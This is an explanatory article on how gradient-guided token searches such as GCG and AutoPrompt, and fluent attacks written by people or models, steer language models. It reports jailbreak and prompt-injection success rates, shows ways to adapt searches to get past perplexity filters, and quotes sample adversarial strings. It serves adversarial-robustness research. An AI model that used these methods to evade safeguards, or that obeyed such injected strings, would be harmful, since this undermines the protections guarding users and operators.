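# Why unnatural token sequences steer text models more easily than fluent text

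## What is an unnatural token sequence, and how does it steer a model?

An unnatural token sequence is a string of words, word fragments and symbols that people would almost never write and to which a language model assigns a very low probability. Most such strings have no notable effect, but automated searches can find a few that make a model produce an output chosen in advance, sometimes a whole sentence word for word. These searches usually produce gibberish, even when the chosen output is plain English, though in principle they could produce readable prose.

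In a harmless example from *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for an input that would make the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, write "Zatrephes modesta is a moth of the family Erebidae." The search returned a string that opens with code punctuation and ends "tinifolia Simon beskrevs modalifoliafamily Bla AllMovie)->Zatre". When that string was the user's whole message, Llama 2 wrote the sentence and added that the moth lives in South Africa. The string looks meaningless apart from a few pieces that seem relevant: the first letters of the genus name, the word "family", and the Swedish "beskrevs" ("was described"), which appears in encyclopedia entries on species.

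### Tokens and perplexity

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Punctuation marks, fragments of code and single bytes can also be tokens. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) put the vocabulary of the Llama models at about 30,000 tokens and that of Falcon, another open model family, at 65,536.

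Given the tokens so far, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. Training adjusts the model to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. To generate a reply, the software running the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Many steering experiments always pick the most probable token, so that the same input gives the same output.

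The same probabilities measure how ordinary a text is. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise:

$$\mathrm{perplexity}(x_{1:n}) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The table compares a fluent four-token phrase with the same tokens in a different order. The probabilities are made up but realistic.

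| Phrase | First token | Second | Third | Fourth | Average surprise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank you very much | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.64 | about 5 |
| very much you Thank | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 7.08 | about 1,190 |

Real text falls between these. In *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, He and Glass (2018) trained a small language model on technical-support chats and measured a perplexity of about 62 on chats it had not seen, which is an average surprise of 4.12. The strings that searches produce have far higher perplexity, about the same as strings of randomly drawn tokens in Cherepanova and Zou's measurements. But improbability alone does not steer a model. A chat model typically replies to a random string that the message makes no sense.

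### Steering and the token-forcing loss

Steering means choosing an input so that the model produces an output fixed in advance. Fluent text can do this, for example by asking the model to repeat a given sentence. Bhargava and colleagues draw on control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to drive a system to a desired state, and define an output as reachable if some input makes the model produce it.

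In their experiments, they took snippets of Wikipedia text, 8 to 32 tokens long, and searched for a short prompt to put before each one that would make a chosen token the model's top prediction for what follows. When the chosen token was the one that came next in Wikipedia, they found a prompt of at most ten tokens more than 97% of the time, in three models of 7 to 40 billion parameters. A harder test drew the chosen tokens evenly from the whole vocabulary, from the most likely continuation to the least likely. Prompts of up to ten tokens still worked for 46% of them in Falcon-7B, and a few of the least likely tokens became the top prediction with four prompt tokens or fewer. These figures are lower bounds, since a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists.

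Those targets were single tokens. For a longer output the search needs a score that registers partial progress, and the usual choice is the token-forcing loss. Write $x$ for the input and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ for the chosen output. Then

$$L(x) = -\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The loss is the total surprise of the chosen output, given the input. Suppose the output has five tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.1, the loss is 11.5 and the chance of the whole output is one in 100,000. At 0.9 per token, the loss is 0.53 and the chance is 59%. A model that always picks the most probable token will write $y$ as soon as every $y_t$ is the most probable token at its position, which can happen well before the loss gets near zero.

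A successful unnatural sequence has very high perplexity, but the output has low perplexity *given* that sequence, and these two perplexities are easy to confuse. The model assigns a very low probability to the sequence, but after reading it, assigns a high probability to a sentence about a moth coming next.

### How a search finds the tokens

Take an input of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000. Changing a single token can be done in about 600,000 ways, and finding the exact effect of each change means running the model once. Gradient-guided token search avoids most of that work. Inside the model every token corresponds to a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient of the loss shows in which direction a small change to those numbers would lower the loss fastest. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the token now at position $i$ and $e'$ that of a possible replacement, the estimated change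 in the loss is

$$(e' - e_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_i} L$$

One backward pass gives this estimate for all the swaps. The estimates are rough because the gradient only describes small steps, and swapping a token is a large one. So the search uses them only to shortlist promising swaps. It runs the model on a sample of these, keeps the one with the lowest true loss, and starts again from the new string. The best-known version is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran it for 500 rounds, testing 512 swaps in each. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) calculated that running it against two models at once takes 513,000 model evaluations, which they put at five to six orders of magnitude more computation than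 comparable attacks on image models.

A simpler method, which fails badly, is to minimize the loss over unrestricted embeddings and then round each one to the nearest real token. He and Glass pushed the embeddings towards real tokens and could force 63% of a dialogue model's ordinary replies before rounding, but none after it.

This procedure does not favour readable text. The loss is conditioned on $x$ but does not include the probability of $x$ itself, so a polite request and a string of brackets get the same score if they make the output equally likely. The starting point does not favour readable text either, since GCG begins by default from a row of exclamation marks and can reach a low loss without ever producing a sentence.

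Anyone who wants readable inputs therefore has to ask for them. The standard way is a fluency penalty, a second term in the objective:

$$L(x) + \lambda R(x)$$

Here $R(x)$ is the average surprise of the input under a language model, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. In 2018, He and Glass set $\lambda$ to 1 when they wanted inputs that a real user might type and to 0 otherwise. With $\lambda$ at 0, the inputs were usually ungrammatical. The set-up has hardly changed since. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), an open toolkit that gathers more than 15 of these search methods, defines the task as finding the string that minimizes a chosen loss, which may also score fluency.

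### From swapped characters to GCG

Choosing swaps by gradient goes back at least to *HotFlip* (2017), which used it to fool a classifier that reads text character by character. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) altered news items so that a summarizing model would include randomly chosen keywords, and did much the same to a translation model. On its largest summarization dataset, changing about two words per item put one keyword into the summary 99.8% of the time, while forcing three keywords took about nine changed words and worked 43% of the time. The altered text also grew stranger as more keywords were forced. On another news dataset, average perplexity rose from 102 for the original text to 160 with one forced keyword and 352 with two.

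He and Glass targeted whole replies rather than keywords. They searched for inputs that would make models trained on dialogue produce any of 1,000 hostile sentences, such as "shut up". When the models always chose their most probable word, the search found working inputs for none of the sentences in models trained on two friendly datasets, and for between 3% and 7% in those trained on film subtitles. It never succeeded when the targets were made of random common words. From these results, exact control looked out of reach, though the models were small and of an older design.

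In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for a short string, called a trigger, that would steer a model when placed before any input from a dataset. For text generation, they sought outputs with roughly the intended content instead of one fixed output. They reasoned that a strong language model continues the user's text grammatically, so it would not produce the same output after every input.

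A year later, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of search for a benign purpose, to draw out what a model had learned. One of its prompts put the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after a film review and had RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, supply the next word. That word gave the right sentiment for 91.4% of reviews. The prompt is gibberish to people, yet it worked better than a sensible hand-written one, "this movie was", which was right for 85.2%.

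GCG is a small modification of AutoPrompt. In each round, AutoPrompt tests token replacements at one position, whereas GCG tests them across all positions. Zou and colleagues used both methods to make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, produce exact target strings averaging 16 tokens, with the search free to choose the whole user message. AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of the strings and GCG on 88%. On Llama 2, the figures were 3% and 57%. Some of the apparent robustness in earlier work may therefore have been due to weak search, and the same may be true when a search for fluent inputs finds nothing.

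### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Researchers have used these searches for quite different ends, and success rates do not carry over from one to another.

Forcing an exact output, such as the moth sentence, is the strictest form of steering because only the chosen string counts as success. Such control has uses beyond producing harmful text. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes searches for inputs that make models reveal hidden instructions, give out chosen web links or generate text endlessly.

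Flipping a classifier's label requires much less, because the model has only a few possible answers and the search only has to move it from one to another. Wallace and colleagues found that putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. They barred the search from using sentiment words such as "amazing", which could have made the task trivial.

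Jailbreaking means getting a chat model to comply with a request it was trained to decline. An attempt succeeds if the model makes any reasonable effort to comply. Zou and colleagues used the token-forcing loss for this too, but only to force a short affirmative opening, after which the model tends to continue on its own. Jailbreaking is much easier than forcing an exact string. On Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt got compliance with 95% of harmful requests when it attacked them one at a time, but it could force only 25% of exact strings.

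A comparison between unnatural and fluent inputs depends a good deal on what the input is meant to make the model do. Fluent text has a natural advantage in jailbreaks, because people talk chatbots out of refusals in ordinary language, with role play or an invented setting. It lacks that advantage when the goal is to make the model output an arbitrary sentence. Forcing an exact output is therefore a cleaner test, and jailbreak results need more careful interpretation.

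### Four explanations

A search can end in gibberish because nothing rewards it for readability, but that doesn't explain why gibberish should work better than readable text. If readable strings steered models just as well, a light fluency penalty would lead the search back to them with little loss of success. Instead, Jain and colleagues saw success rates fall as they gave the penalty more weight. There are four possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

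The search-space explanation is that unnatural sequences steer models more easily because a search has far more strings to choose from when it can ignore the rules of language. The untrained-region explanation is that these sequences are off-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, so training never fixed how the model should behave on them. The non-robust-feature explanation is that they concentrate patterns that models learned from real text, which predict well on ordinary data but which small, deliberate changes to the input can reverse. The tokenization explanation is that a search over tokens can exploit rare tokens and unusual ways of splitting text, which ordinary writing seldom produces.

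## How much more control do unnatural sequences give than fluent text?

Penalizing improbable text makes a search less successful, by an amount that depends on how readable the text has to be. Running the same search at many levels of readability and measuring how much control it achieves at each is therefore more informative than comparing one success rate for gibberish with one for prose.

### Making one word the next word

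Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, did this with Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Their search, an extension of GCG, keeps eight strings at a time, each selected with a different weight on the fluency penalty, so one run yields strings ranging from nearly fluent to nearly random. Every string was 12 tokens long. The task was to make a chosen word the model's most likely next token. The search had to reject any string containing that word, because otherwise it often produced strings that just repeated the word.

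They scored control by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. If the target's logit exceeds that of its strongest rival by $d$, the target is $e^d$ times as probable as the rival, so any positive difference puts the target first. For the target "dog", the series included these strings:

| Perplexity | Logit difference | Probability of "dog" relative to its strongest rival | String |
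|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | −1.58 | 0.2 times | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
| 94 | 1.13 | 3 times | animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your |
| 208 | 3.24 | 26 times | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
| 341 | 3.59 | 36 times | canine not running and shown by 1. >The |
| 6,718 | 4.57 | 97 times | canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The |
| 18,840 | 4.62 | 101 times | canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\\> The |

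The first gains in control require little increase in perplexity. Changing the last word of the top string from "a" to "your" was enough to put "dog" first, at a perplexity of 91. The logit difference rises by 6.20 from the top row to the bottom, and 78% of that rise has happened by a perplexity of 208. As perplexity grows 55-fold from 341 to 18,840, the logit difference rises by only about 1. The final step, from 6,718 to 18,840, adds 0.05.

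The other two targets in the table show the same pattern. The gain reaches 85% of its total by a perplexity of 128 for "AI", and 80% by a perplexity of 115 for "grand". Most of the extra control therefore comes before the text turns to gibberish, so a search that ends at a perplexity of 10,000 or more has moved much further from English than necessary.

The string "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" has a perplexity of 208, which is still within the range of real text. Short extracts have higher perplexity than long ones because the model has little context to go on. Twelve-token extracts from the Pile, Pythia's training data, average about 40, with one standard deviation above the mean at 121 and two at about 365. The string is not good English, but it could pass for part of a badly copied web page. The easy gains in control come from text that is strange but possible, and the table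 does not show that well-written sentences would do as well.

The figures are also rough. Thompson and colleagues ran the search only twice per target word, and their results varied a lot between runs. When they used the same method 60 times to excite a single neuron, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. They also note that swapping one token at a time is a poor way to find fluent text. If a word consists of two tokens, replacing either one usually breaks the word, so the search rejects the change even when replacing both would have helped. A better search for readable text might narrow the gap.

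The results are less consistent for neurons than for words. For one neuron in an early layer, the activation was 2.59 at a perplexity of 82, 4.71 at 549 and 6.71 at 156,520, and more than half of the gain came after the text was no longer fluent. For a neuron in a later layer, it was 3.03 at 94 and only 3.62 at 7,854. How much control is lost by keeping the text fluent evidently depends on the search's target.

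In a larger test from the same work, Thompson and colleagues compared optimized strings with real text. They picked 50 random directions in the model's internal state at each of seven layers and looked for the strings that pushed the state furthest along each one, both by running their search and by scanning 100 million tokens of the Pile. With no limit on perplexity, the search beat the real passages. When they counted only strings with a perplexity below about 400, the real passages did slightly better. In this experiment, the search had an advantage only when it could use strings unlike ordinary text.

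The evidence so far concerns a single token or a single internal quantity. Gibberish may have a larger advantage over fluent text when the same few input tokens must control a longer output. In the summarization attacks of Cheng and colleagues, the altered articles grew stranger with each additional keyword, which is consistent with this, but the attacks did not vary the fluency limit.

### Jailbreaks under a fluency limit

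Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, measured what such a limit costs an attacker who wants a chat model to comply with harmful requests. They used 300 requests and ten open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. To judge fluency by the same standard for every model, they built a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it and nothing else. It rests on counts of token pairs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and forum posts:

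$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

Here $C$ is the number of times a token or pair occurs, and every pair gets one extra count so that unseen pairs have a nonzero probability. The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt and rejects the prompt if any window has a bigram perplexity of 38,276 or more. Boreiko and colleagues chose that threshold so that 99.9% of natural text would pass.

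The comparison covers five attacks. Two of them, GCG and a random search, search for tokens without regard to readability. The random search tries arbitrary token swaps and keeps the ones that help. The other three aim for readable text. AutoDAN has a language model rewrite a population of prompts and keeps the best. PAIR has a language model rephrase the request after each failure. BEAST builds a suffix from tokens to which the target model assigns high probability. The table gives the average attack success rate, which is the share of requests the model complied with.

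| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | about 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The last column shows that token searches depend only partly on gibberish, although the middle column alone suggests they depend on it completely. Boreiko and colleagues made a small change to both searches so that they accepted only swaps that pass the filter, and both recovered most of their success. Earlier adaptive attacks on perplexity filters, including those of Jain and colleagues, had done badly, and Boreiko and colleagues argue that those results gave a false sense of security.

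The strings that pass this filter still aren't readable, so the drop of only a few percentage points doesn't show how much a token search would lose if its strings had to be readable. The median perplexity of the random search's suffixes, measured with Llama 2 7B in windows of eight tokens, fell from 784,487 to 56,338 after adaptation. Guessing uniformly from Llama 2's whole vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 30,000, so the model predicts even the adapted suffixes less well than that. They contain more English words than the original suffixes, but in no sensible order. The experiment shows that a search can give up the most extreme gibberish and lose little control, which agrees with the flat end of the "dog" table.

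The 89% is partly due to the hand-written template in plain English, inside which the random search changes 25 tokens. GCG is a fairer example of what an unnatural sequence can do alone, because it adds only a suffix to the request. Its average of 28% is not far above AutoDAN's 22%.

The ranking also changes from model to model. On Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 36% of requests, while none of the three readable methods exceeded 4%. On Gemma 2 2B, AutoDAN reached 61% and GCG 32%. The methods had different stopping rules and used different amounts of computation. AutoDAN and PAIR also relied on Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, to do the writing, and a stronger model might have done much better.

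Requiring fluency reduces the random search's success much more when the filter is strict. On the first 50 requests, the search succeeded against Llama 2 7B 90% of the time with no filter and 62% with the standard bigram filter, which passes 99.9% of ordinary prompts. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the threshold so that 95% of natural text passed, the search had difficulty exceeding 25%. They also tried a filter based on Llama 2's own perplexity, again set to pass 99.9% of ordinary prompts. Success was still 62%, but the search needed about four and a half times as much computation, so part of the effect of requiring fluency can be extra computation rather than more failures.

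The gap was also much smaller on a newer model. Against Llama 2 7B, the unadapted random search relied heavily on token pairs that never occur in the trillion-token collection. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it used much more common pairs even without the filter, and adding the filter lowered its success rate only from 97% to 96%. Boreiko and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the newer model on attack inputs, which would have made gibberish less useful against it, but they have no direct evidence.

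### Misleading a classifier with natural phrases

Classifiers allow a cleaner comparison, because the same short trigger goes in front of every input and the only measure is the drop in accuracy. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, compared readable triggers with the gibberish produced by Wallace and colleagues' method. They found the readable triggers by searching over the numerical input of a text generator, a network trained to turn random numbers into English phrases, rather than by swapping tokens. They kept the search close to inputs for which the generator writes well, and from 256 starting points they picked the trigger that best combined effect and fluency. Both methods used the same vocabulary, which for the sentiment task excluded words that express sentiment.

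| Task and true label | No trigger | Readable trigger | Gibberish trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, positive | 89.0% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Sentiment, negative | 82.6% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Inference, entailment | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inference, neutral | 86.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Inference, contradiction | 79.8% | 26.8% | 23.0% |

The figures are the classifier's accuracy with eight-word triggers, so lower means a stronger attack. In the inference task, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Gibberish lowered accuracy at least as much as readable triggers in every row, but the differences were small. On film reviews, the drop from readable triggers was 84% as large as the drop from gibberish for positive reviews and 93% as large for negative ones.

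"Readable" is again a relative term. The trigger for positive reviews was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", which is partly grammatical but has no clear meaning. When Song and colleagues asked crowd workers whether texts were natural, the workers accepted 44% of the readable attack texts, 23% of the gibberish ones and 83% of the real ones. The comparison is therefore between gibberish and text that is only about a third of the way from gibberish to real text. It is unknown how much accuracy would fall under triggers that people accept as often as real sentences.

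A more recent experiment seems to reverse the result. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) restricted Wallace and colleagues' search to common part-of-speech patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and added a perplexity penalty. Three-word triggers from this search, placed in front of positive reviews, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 4%, compared with 8.6% for the unrestricted search. In front of negative reviews, the unrestricted search reduced accuracy more, to 9.3% compared with 12.1%.

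However, these triggers could contain sentiment words. One of the readable ones was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and a classifier could understandably call a text negative because of those words. The unrestricted search also found sentiment words, including "sucks lifeless lifeless". Triggers from both searches lowered accuracy far more than the hand-written "bad bad bad", which left it at 38%, so the choice of words still mattered. But when an input may simply state the desired answer, requiring it to be readable weakens it little, since plain statements are among the most effective inputs.

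### When fluent text does better

The same point applies to text generation. Thompson and colleagues banned the target word from the input, but a real attacker can ask for the output, quote it or lead up to it.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained language models to write fluent prompts that elicit a chosen output. They first had a target model answer many prompts, then trained a second model, the investigator, to guess each prompt from its answer. Further training rewarded the investigator for making the chosen output more probable and for writing fluent, varied prompts. To elicit "over the lazy dog", for example, a fluent prompt can ask the model to repeat the phrase or can supply the words that usually precede it, "The quick brown fox jumps". Some investigators learned to use almost only repetition until the researchers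 penalized strategies that had already been found. Cherepanova and Zou also compared their gibberish prompts with plain requests for the same text.

On a set of harmful requests, Li and colleagues' investigator models succeeded every time against Llama 3.1 8B and 98% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B, both well above GCG's rates. The compute budgets are not comparable, since an investigator needs long training but can then write a prompt for a new target at once, while GCG starts over each time. Still, for the 8B model, a fluent prompt existed for every request in the set, and a trained investigator could find it.

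Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, used a method closer to token search and still found that fluent strings could outperform unnatural ones. At the first token of a reply, they compared the model's highest logit for a refusing word with its highest logit for an agreeing one. They then searched for suffixes that would close this gap, using only tokens that were likely under the model at that point, usually fewer than a hundred. The resulting suffixes mostly resemble the polite phrases chatbots use to begin their answers. Among the examples they list, the median perplexity is 23 for the five fluent suffixes and 29,885 for the three from GCG, a difference so large that the small sample hardly matters.

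When used one at a time across 13 models, fluent suffixes, GCG suffixes and random strings all succeeded on about 31% of requests. Random strings did as well as optimized ones, which is a reason to doubt the set-up. Li and Liu put a short affirmative opening after every suffix, and in their main results that opening alone averaged about 35%, the same as with a GCG suffix in front of it. They also searched only on the smallest model in each family and reused the suffixes unchanged on all requests and on larger models. GCG works best when it can fit a string to one request and one model. The experiment therefore shows that these gibberish suffixes had no advantage when reused across requests and models, but leaves open whether they would have had one if fitted to a single request and model.

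With eight suffixes per model, and a request counted as a success if any of them worked, the fluent set succeeded on 76.9% of requests, the GCG set on 64.7% and the random set on 54.4%. Li and Liu attribute the fluent set's lead to its variety. Its suffixes tended to fail on different requests (the average correlation between failures was 0.22), while failures within the other two sets overlapped more. They had built the fluent set with two search methods and several objectives, whereas the GCG runs differed only in their random starting point, so a more varied set of GCG strings might have done as well.

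Adding a perplexity filter greatly widened the difference. With prompts above a perplexity of 1,000 rejected, the fluent set still reached 76.0%, while the GCG set reached only 1.0%. The random set kept 52.7%, even though random characters aren't fluent. Li and Liu applied the filter to the whole prompt, where an ordinary request lowers the overall perplexity despite a strange suffix. *FLRT* (2024), a study of fluent attacks, also recommends measuring the whole prompt, because some earlier work had scored only the attack string. Boreiko and colleagues instead measure perplexity in every window of eight tokens. Perplexity figures from these experiments therefore can't be compared directly.

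### People and capable models as writers

Fluent text has the clearest advantage when a person or a strong language model writes it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. (A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material, such as an e-mail or web page, that a model reads while working for someone else.) The researchers used gradient-based token search, two automated methods in which language models write and revise readable text, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of cases, the people collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search with a language model succeeded 69% of the time.

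Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend working with readable text instead. Their recommendation is as much about convenience as power. Against one defense for which they reported both methods, the gradient method had a 96% success rate and a language model trained by reinforcement learning had 98%. Hundreds of people who each try different ideas also have an obvious advantage over one automated search, whatever kind of text it produces.

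*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) directly compares unnatural and readable attacks on agents, which are models that use tools such as e-mail and calendars. It tested whether each attack could make an agent carry out a hidden instruction in 80 combinations of user task and attacker's goal. GCG placed 15 optimized tokens before a plain statement of the goal and 15 after it, and ran for 800 rounds with 256 candidates in each. The readable method, TAP, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write injections and revise them based on the agent's response. When each attack had to work across many tasks, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time.

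TAP's success depended heavily on which model wrote its prompts. When the smaller GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 in the same test, TAP's success rate fell to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's. The gap between fluent text and gibberish can therefore change even when the target and the tasks stay the same. The weak results of PAIR and AutoDAN in the experiments of Boreiko and colleagues may partly reflect the much older model that wrote their prompts.

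GCG may also have underperformed. In two of the four task domains, Hofer and colleagues replaced its gradient-based choice of tokens with a random choice, and the success rate was, if anything, higher (about 33% with random choice, against 25% with gradients). If the gradients were no help, the 24.1% is more a measure of one search under one budget than of the best 30 tokens that exist. GCG also matched or beat TAP on office tasks.

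TAP succeeded against GPT-5 about 5% of the time. GCG needs access to a model's internals, so Hofer and colleagues could only reuse strings optimized on open models, and fewer than 1% of those attempts worked. This comparison combines two disadvantages for GCG, unreadable text and optimization on a different model. Strings optimized on Qwen3-4B kept a good part of their effect on larger Qwen models, where they succeeded roughly 22% to 36% of the time, but they succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

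Human attackers also still succeed, though not often. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a team led by the security company Gray Swan AI (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, including those by beginners, so they can't be compared with the success rate of a search that tests thousands of strings before submitting one.

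Some readable strings have little effect, however. *FlipJev* (2026) describes suffixes that change the answers of Jev, a model that gives decisions about documents in a fixed format. The best general-purpose suffixes changed the answer for 122 of 264 new documents, or 46%. Explicit commands, the most obvious kind of readable attack, had almost no effect, even when repeated 30 times. The best starting point for the search was a readable question about whether a particular answer was accurate, which contained no instruction. Five of the nine general-purpose suffixes kept its wording as a frame. The most useful string here combined ordinary language with text found by the search, and finding the right question mattered more than choosing between natural and unnatural text.

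### What the gap is

A search that swaps tokens usually gains more control over a model's output if it may ignore fluency. This holds under fairly narrow conditions: the model, the chosen output, the number of input tokens and the number of strings tested are all fixed, and the input may not simply ask for the output. The best string overall can't be worse than the best fluent one, but the size of the advantage has to be measured. Allowing extreme rather than mild gibberish adds little control, but control falls quickly as the fluency limit approaches ordinary text. On Llama 2 7B, a search helped by a readable template succeeded 90% of the time with no fluency filter and about 25% of the time with a filter that passes 95% of natural text.

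A person or a capable model can write at any length, ask for things directly and respond to what the target does. On current systems, these attackers often do better than token search, so the advantage of unnatural text doesn't hold for attackers in general. The question is why moving even a short way from ordinary text helps so much when a search has none of these abilities and can change only a few tokens.

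## Does ignoring the rules of language simply give the search more to choose from?

According to the search-space explanation, better strings exist outside ordinary language than inside it, and a search reaches good strings more easily when it doesn't have to keep every intermediate version readable.

### Counting the strings

The best string overall can't be worse than the best fluent one, because an unrestricted search includes the fluent strings too. How much better it can be depends partly on how many more strings the unrestricted search includes.

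A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of Pythia's, gives $50{,}000^{12}$ possible 12-token strings, or about $10^{56}$. The definition of perplexity limits how many of these can be fluent. A 12-token string has a perplexity of at most $P$ only if the model gives it a probability of at least $P^{-12}$. The probabilities of all 12-token strings add up to 1, so at most $P^{12}$ strings can qualify. Real extracts of this length have an average perplexity of about 40, and at most $40^{12}$ strings, or about $10^{19}$, can be that fluent. That is at most about one string in $10^{37}$.

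A toy model can roughly estimate how much the extra strings could help. Suppose each string, fluent or not, gets an independent random score from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of $N$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ on average.

| Perplexity limit | Number of 12-token strings, at most | Best score in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $10^{19}$ | 9.4 |
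| 121 | $10^{25}$ | 10.7 |
| 365 | $10^{31}$ | 11.9 |
| 10,000 | $10^{48}$ | 14.9 |
| none | $10^{56}$ | 16.1 |

A set of strings $10^{37}$ times as large raises the best score from about 9 standard deviations to about 16. The advantage is real but modest for so many extra strings, because the best score grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of strings.

The toy model gets the shape of the curve wrong. By its formula, 23% of the gain between perplexities of 72 and 18,840 should occur by a perplexity of 208, but for Thompson and colleagues' "dog" strings, the figure was 78%. The comparison is rough because the formula's count of strings within each perplexity limit is only an upper bound, but strings just outside ordinary text seem to be more useful than their number alone suggests.

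The model also leaves out the ceiling on real scores, which exists because the token-forcing loss can't fall below zero. If a fluent string already gives the chosen output a probability of 0.99, a perfect unnatural string can add only one percentage point. Fluent strings also aren't a random sample, because they include plain requests for the output, which score far better than an average string.

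### Inputs must be able to tell outputs apart

Counting gives a firmer result when the output can be anything at all. A model that always picks the most probable token gives exactly one reply to each input, so a set of inputs can't produce more outputs than it has members. To be able to force every possible output of $m$ tokens, someone needs at least $m$ unrestricted input tokens. With inputs of perplexity 40 or less, the requirement rises to

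$$n \ge m\,\frac{\ln 50{,}000}{\ln 40} \approx 2.9\,m$$

For outputs of 12 tokens, that means inputs of at least 12 unrestricted tokens or 36 fluent ones. Better search or training cannot remove this difference. However, nearly all of these outputs are themselves gibberish. Ordinary sentences are so much rarer that the same calculation no longer shows an advantage for unnatural inputs when the output must be an ordinary sentence.

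The length of the output does matter in practice. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping and colleagues used GCG to make Llama 2 write a fixed number, and varied how many digits it had and how many tokens the attack used. Longer numbers needed longer attacks. The relationship looked at least proportional, but the results were noisy, and a stronger search might have found shorter attacks.

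When the output is a single token, there are more than enough prompts to cover every output. Falcon has 65,536 possible outputs and about $10^{48}$ possible ten-token prompts. Even at a perplexity of 40, there could be up to $10^{16}$ prompts. Yet Bhargava and colleagues failed to find a working prompt for more than half of the targets they sampled uniformly. When the target was among the 75 tokens to which Falcon-7B already gave the highest probability, they found one 89% of the time.

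An earlier theoretical treatment had considered only "meaningful sentences" as inputs, a restriction that Bhargava and colleagues deliberately dropped. They first tried short prompts built up one token at a time, then used GCG for prompts of four to ten tokens. Among the evenly drawn targets they reached, the required prompt length was nearly unrelated to how highly the model ranked the target token at the start. They didn't measure how many of the same targets fluent prompts could reach, which would have tested the search-space explanation directly.

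They also proved a limit on control for a single layer of self-attention, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. Suppose that $k$ prompt tokens precede some fixed text. The fixed text on its own produces a certain output vector at each position. Let $d$ be the length of the part of that vector that points away from the desired output. The desired output is out of reach if, at any position,

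$$d > k\gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the length of the longest vector among the prompt tokens. If that length stays the same, each additional token raises the limit by the same amount, whether or not the tokens form a sentence. The theorem covers only one layer and shows only when control is impossible, so it doesn't rule out a fluency gap, but it gives no reason to expect one.

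### How a search for fluent text gets stuck

The table's best scores assume that a search can examine every string, but a standard GCG run examines only 256,000. If scores were independent, this would amount to 256,000 random draws, and the best would be about 5 standard deviations above the mean whether the set contained $10^{19}$ strings or $10^{56}$.

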